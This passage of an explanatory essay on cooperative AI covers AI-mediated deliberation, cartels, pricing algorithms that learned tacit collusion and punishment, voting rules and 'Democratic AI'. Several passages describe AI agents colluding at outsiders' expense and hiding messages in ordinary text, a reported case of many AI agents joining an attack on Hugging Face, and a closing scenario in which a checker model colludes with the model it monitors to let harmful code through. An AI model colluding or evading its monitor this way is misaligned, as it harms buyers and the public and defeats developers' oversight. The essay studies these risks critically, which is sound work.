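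That is reassuring, but the measure is rough, since people's positions on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in their survey responses. Outside readers also judged whether the statements included the minority view, and their judgments did not differ significantly between the AI and the human mediators.

The minority fared less well in people's own opinions. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups shifted more towards the majority when more of the statements favoured it (p = 0.37). A good argument may have persuaded some people, while others may have gone along with the majority after learning they were outnumbered. The data cannot separate these explanations, although people wrote privately, which should reduce the pressure to conform.

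It is also unclear how long the agreement lasts. Participants gave their views immediately before and after a session of about an hour, with no later survey. Even at the time, they reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in 30%. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met for three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Each session covered three new questions, so the assembly did not test whether changes in view lasted even a week.

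Real assemblies usually hear from experts, but this one did not. The system cannot check facts, so it could help a group agree on something false. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes a different criticism, that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic debate. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who write privately to a machine may miss the chance to get to know one another. This could make agreement less durable, since people may find it easier to abandon a statement than to break a promise to someone they have met.

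The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite much speculation about such tools, researchers have done relatively little to test whether they work. A follow-up could survey the same people after three months and compare them with people who had only read one another's opinions. It should also give participants something to lose, because people can endorse a statement about taxes without giving anything up, whereas McKee's players gave up real money every time they cooperated. If groups that had used the system were more willing to put money into a joint project they had agreed on, that would be much better evidence that they had found common ground.

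## Who loses from better cooperation, and who decides what the group wants?

People who cooperate may do so at someone else's expense. Two rival shopkeepers who come to trust each other might share a delivery van, or they might agree to raise their prices. Either would leave the pair better off overall, but higher prices would hurt their customers. Dafoe and colleagues accept that research on cooperation could do harm and describe three ways it might.

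### Outsiders, threats and punishment

Cooperation can harm anyone who isn't part of it. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the dark web let criminals who have never met deal with one another more safely. Bidders at an auction can agree to keep the price down, and companies can lobby together for subsidies. Many rules exist to stop people from cooperating, such as those against students sharing exam answers and journal reviewers taking money from authors.

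The skills that make cooperation possible also help with deception and with coercion, which means using threats or force to get something from someone. An agent that understands what its partner needs also knows what the partner can't do without. An agent that can make its honest messages convincing has learned much of what it needs to deceive others. The ability to commit makes threats believable as well as promises. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who cannot turn the wheel makes a believable threat to keep driving straight.

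Cooperation also often relies on coercion and rivalry, so it may be hard to have it without them. Two firms can trust a contract because a court will punish whichever breaks it. Rivalry between groups has plausibly driven much of the cooperation within them. It is also a good way to train agents, because the opponents improve as the agents do. A developer who trains teams of agents against one another may therefore get agents that are good at working with their own team and at beating everyone else.

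### Would it help if everyone got better at cooperating?

Even so, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend to leave people better off overall. They offer this hypothesis as a baseline for further research and give three arguments for it.

They define cooperation as benefiting those who cooperate, and treat harm to outsiders as a side effect. They find it plausible that the direct gains will often outweigh this harm if most people become better at cooperating, but this depends on the social context, as a cartel shows. Suppose a product costs £2 to make, and competition keeps its price at £2. Eighty people buy one each, and ten of them drop out for every £1 the price rises. If the sellers act as one, they earn most by charging £6.

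| | Competition | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £2 | £6 |
| Buyers | 80 | 40 |
| Sellers' profit | £0 | £160 |
| Buyers' gain (what they would have paid, minus the price) | £320 | £80 |
| Total | £320 | £240 |

The sellers gain £160 by cooperating, but the buyers lose £240. The direct benefit of cooperation is therefore smaller than its side effect.

Buyers who were equally well organised could resist, for example by refusing to pay more than £3, which is why the hypothesis covers only "broadly distributed" gains. But with two sellers, each gains £80 from the cartel, while the 80 original buyers lose an average of £3 each. A seller would therefore pay far more than a buyer for an AI system that helped its owner cooperate. Even if everyone could get the same system, the few people with the most at stake would probably use it first.

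The next argument is that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched, while improvements in cooperation add up. Dafoe and colleagues think this is most true of coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. Even then, the improvements cancel out only if both parties improve equally. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, leading language models often accepted a worse deal from a pushy teammate, so someone whose assistant made threats could currently gain at the expense of someone whose assistant didn't. Even when the improvements do cancel out, the money spent on them is gone. Two firms that each spend £1 million on lawyers to threaten each other may gain no advantage and be £2 million poorer between them.

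Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence in their argument about destructive coercion. They observe that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, because leaders who have them treat one another with much more restraint. The record is too short to show whether nuclear weapons reduce expected harm. Suppose deterrence cuts the yearly chance of a major war from 5% to 0.5%, but nuclear weapons make such a war 100 times as destructive. The expected harm is then ten times higher, even though there is a 78% chance of 50 years without a major war.

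Finally, Dafoe and colleagues argue that the larger cooperative structures that formed in evolution and human history seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. But a structure can be effective without making people better off. Many states grew by conquering their neighbours, whose losses don't show up in a comparison of the structures that survived. If rivalry drove the growth of these larger structures, as Dafoe and colleagues think plausible, then other groups lost when these structures succeeded.

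The hypothesis seems reasonable for skills that spread widely, but nothing guarantees that AI will spread them. Researchers could also favour skills that help with cooperation more than with coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest cheap talk, since an agent can ignore messages that bring it no benefit. Contracts that several parties sign may also be safer than commitments that one party makes alone. In Chicken, a driver can use a commitment made alone as a threat, while a contract between the two drivers could require both to swerve. But these safeguards protect only the people taking part, and the members of a cartel could also use cheap talk and contracts.

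### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Sellers may be able to collude without talking to each other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing programs would learn to behave like a cartel without being told to. Such programs were already common. In a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

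The main experiment simulated a market with two firms that had equal costs and sold similar products. In each period, each firm's program chose one of 15 prices, at the same time as the other. The prices ranged from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, which is what one owner of both firms would charge. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations.

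The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a value for every price in every situation, which here means 3,375 entries. After each period, it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, suppose the old value is 10, the profit is 0.6 and the best value in the next situation is 12. The new value is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (0.6 + 0.95 × 12) = 10.3. At first the programs chose prices at random, and over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest value. They started with no information about the market and could not send messages.

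Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the "profit gain":

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means a perfect cartel. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across different settings for how the programs learned and explored. If each firm would have earned £100 under full competition and £200 in a perfect cartel, this gain would have given it £170 to £190.

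A program may charge high prices without colluding, simply because it has not discovered that a lower price would be more profitable. To test for collusion, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. This retaliation made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The programs had learned the kind of punishment that sustains cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

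Two further tests support this explanation. Punishment works only on a program that values future profit. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ, the weight given to future profit, to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. The limited choice of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 percentage points. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish anyone, also made only modest gains.

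Collusion was weaker with more firms but did not disappear. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Early experiments with human sellers rarely found silent collusion among three and almost never among four, although some later experiments did. Collusion weakened most when one firm entered and left the market at random. The profit gain then fell below 60%, and punishments were often too mild to make cheating unprofitable.

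The main reason to doubt that this would happen in a real market is that the programs learn slowly. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if each period lasts five minutes. But prices began to rise much earlier, and firms could train their programs in a simulation first. To test how much of that training would carry over, Calvano and colleagues gave the trained programs new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

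The Hanabi agents had the same difficulty with strangers, because each pair had developed its own conventions. That difficulty was a fault to fix in Hanabi, but among pricing programs it protects buyers, at least for a while. A training method that helped the programs coordinate with strangers would remove that protection.

Agents built on language models may not have to learn so slowly, since their training data includes human accounts of how cartels work, and they can also send messages. *Colosseum* (2026), which is about auditing groups of AI agents for collusion, cites research on language-model agents that divide markets among themselves and on agents that hide messages in ordinary-looking text. How often agents would do either in a real market probably depends a lot on their owners' instructions and on what they can see of one another's prices.

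Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, and Calvano's programs never made one. But the authorities can demand a copy of a program and run it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a manager. They would have to run the competing firms' programs together, because a program on its own would have no other program to collude with, and they would have to run them for a long time.

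### Whose cooperation do we want?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents can fail. The examples in the table come from the experiments and the road problem described earlier.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | two Hanabi agents interpret the same hint differently |
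| Conflict | agents with different goals fail to cooperate | 100 assistants send all their users down road B |
| Collusion | agents cooperate where we want them to compete | pricing programs keep prices high |

Better cooperative skills should reduce the first two failures, but they could make collusion worse. Collusion also happens outside markets. In August 2026, METR reported that hundreds of AI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

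Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on whose interests are considered. Workers in a union agree not to undercut one another's wages, and employers who set a maximum wage similarly agree not to outbid one another. Many countries protect unions but ban such agreements between employers, because their lawmakers have considered the interests of people outside each group. A researcher who wants to improve joint welfare therefore has to decide who belongs to the group before choosing how to combine its members' interests.

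### Three people and a bus timetable

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are the only passengers on a bus, and the current timetable is worth £6, £6 and £3 a week to them. In each of the three cases below, the company is choosing between the current timetable and one proposal.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total | Worst-off | Votes for the change | Which rule adopts it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current timetable | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 3 | | |
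| Express bus | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 2 of 3 | majority vote only |
| Earlier bus | 12 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 2 | 1 of 3 | adding up benefits only |
| Bus that stops everywhere | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 1 of 3 | protecting the worst-off only |

Everyone could agree on all the figures and still disagree about every proposal. The vote for the express bus does not account for Cara losing three times as much as either Ann or Ben gains. Adding up benefits favours the earlier bus, even though that bus leaves the person who has least worse off. Protecting the worst-off person costs Ann and Ben £2 each and gives Cara £1 more.

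Payments can sometimes settle the matter. If Ann gave Ben and Cara £2 each in return for the earlier bus, the three would end up with £8, £7 and £4. Everyone would be better off than now, and the plan would satisfy all three rules. But it needs someone to collect the money, and Ann has to be able to pay. It would not work if the £12 stood for time with her children.

The company also needs more information to add up benefits than to hold a vote. Besides which timetable each person prefers, it has to know how much they care, and people may lie about that. Ben loses £1 from the earlier bus, but he could block it by claiming to lose £10.

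Dafoe and colleagues point to a family of rules called Groves mechanisms, which can make honesty each person's best choice when payments are possible. In one version, Ben has to pay for whatever his claim costs the others, on the same principle as Pigou's toll. If he blocks the earlier bus, Ann misses out on £6 and Cara avoids losing £1, so he owes £5, which is more than the £1 he was trying to save. The money must go to someone outside the group, or Ann and Cara would have reasons to lie as well.

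When there are more than two options, majority voting may not produce a clear winner. If Ann ranks three timetables A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cara ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever timetable the company picks, a majority would rather have another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule for three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. Researchers have since found good rules by relaxing some of the conditions, but somebody has to decide which ones to relax.

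### A rule that won votes

Researchers can try to leave this choice to the people affected. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to find a rule for sharing money that players would vote for.

Four people played ten rounds of an investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal number each, from 2 to 10 depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a sharing rule divided it among them. Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of their 10 coins, and the others put in all 2 of theirs. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows what three traditional rules would pay out, and how the AI's rule did in votes against each.

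| Rule | To the rich player | To each of the others | Votes for the AI's rule instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins put in ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins put in ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Each traditional rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player who puts in a coin gets back only 0.4, so contributions fell as people learned to rely on others. The libertarian rule removes the temptation to rely on others but leaves the initial inequality in place. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example starts with 10 coins and ends up with 7.5. Real rich players put in less under this rule when the others had less, which left a smaller fund for everyone.

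Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people played. The AI then tested rules for sharing on these virtual players and learned to win as many of their votes as possible. The virtual players' votes depended on how much they received relative to their starting coins. New groups of people played under both the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final game for more money.

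The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to design rules and paid them £2 for every vote they won, yet 62.4% of new players preferred the AI's rule to theirs. In the most unequal groups, however, the AI's rule won 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is too close to an even split to show that players preferred either one.

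### What a vote leaves out

Winning votes is a clear objective, but each vote counts the same whether the player gains one coin or loses five. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They think this matters less in their game, where the disadvantaged players outnumber the rich one.

The researchers also trained a version of their system with simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it learned to pay mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the fourth. With real people this failed, because the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost, including the poorer players. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the original AI rule. The rich player was safe from the majority only because the majority needed their coins, so a minority with nothing the majority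 needs would not have this protection.

Koster and colleagues suggest changing the system's objective so that it also protects minorities, much as laws do in a democracy. That would probably help, but someone would have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly. The researchers had already made several such choices before anyone voted, including what the game was about and which rival rules to offer.

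In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name "Democratic AI". They describe the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. It needs leaders who can make strategic decisions, organisations that speak for different parts of the public, and debate in which people may change their minds. Some theorists also think certain conflicts should stay open, which a system that looks for the winning policy doesn't allow.

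Koster and colleagues had already said they did not support "AI government" and that elected representatives should still decide which policies to adopt. This answers the worry about who holds power, but not the point about people changing their minds. A system that maximises votes takes people's preferences as they are, but citizens often work out what they want by arguing about it. Even an hour of mediation by the Habermas Machine changed some people's views. People could therefore vote for different policies before and after a discussion, and the goal of maximising votes gives no basis for choosing which vote to follow.

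### Good cooperation towards bad ends

Cooperative AI as a whole also takes preferences as given and leaves alignment largely to other researchers. Dafoe and colleagues specify that these are "fundamental" preferences, so people can still change their minds about how to get what they want. But the field has no test for whether an agent's goals are good.

A critic could say this gets the order wrong. Suppose a company has accidentally trained its purchasing agent to close as many deals as possible, whatever the price. Better cooperative skills would help the agent understand suppliers, keep its promises and reach agreements quickly. The negotiations would succeed by the agents' own preferences, but the company would overpay for everything. It would lose less money with a less skilled agent that closed fewer deals.

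The reply is that aligned agents still need to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents aligned with different people can come into conflict when those people's interests diverge, as with the 100 route assistants. Errors can also build up along a chain of agents. If each of 20 agents does its part correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the chain succeeds only 82% of the time.

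Both sides are right about different cases:

| | Agents cooperate poorly | Agents cooperate well |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent does what its owner wants | owners miss gains they could have shared, as on the two roads | owners share those gains, but outsiders may pay, as in a cartel |
| Agents pursue goals their owners don't want | each agent can do harm, but they rarely combine | agents can combine towards ends that no owner chose |

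Cooperative skill is most clearly useful when the agents are aligned and their success harms nobody outside the group. It is most dangerous when the agents are misaligned, which is a good reason not to let work on cooperation advance much faster than work on alignment. The pricing programs fit the top right of the table. They earned their owners more money, as intended, so better alignment with those owners would not have helped the buyers.

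The two fields also meet within AI safety, because a growing number of plans for safer AI involve several AI systems. Suppose a company uses one model to check another's code, and the checker catches 90% of harmful changes. If both models have developed goals the company doesn't share, and they are good at cooperating, the checker could start letting harmful changes through. The company might never find out if it had tested the checker only on examples and not together with the model it checks. Hammond and colleagues note that developers still test most systems in isolation, and they call for new tests for collusion among agents working together.
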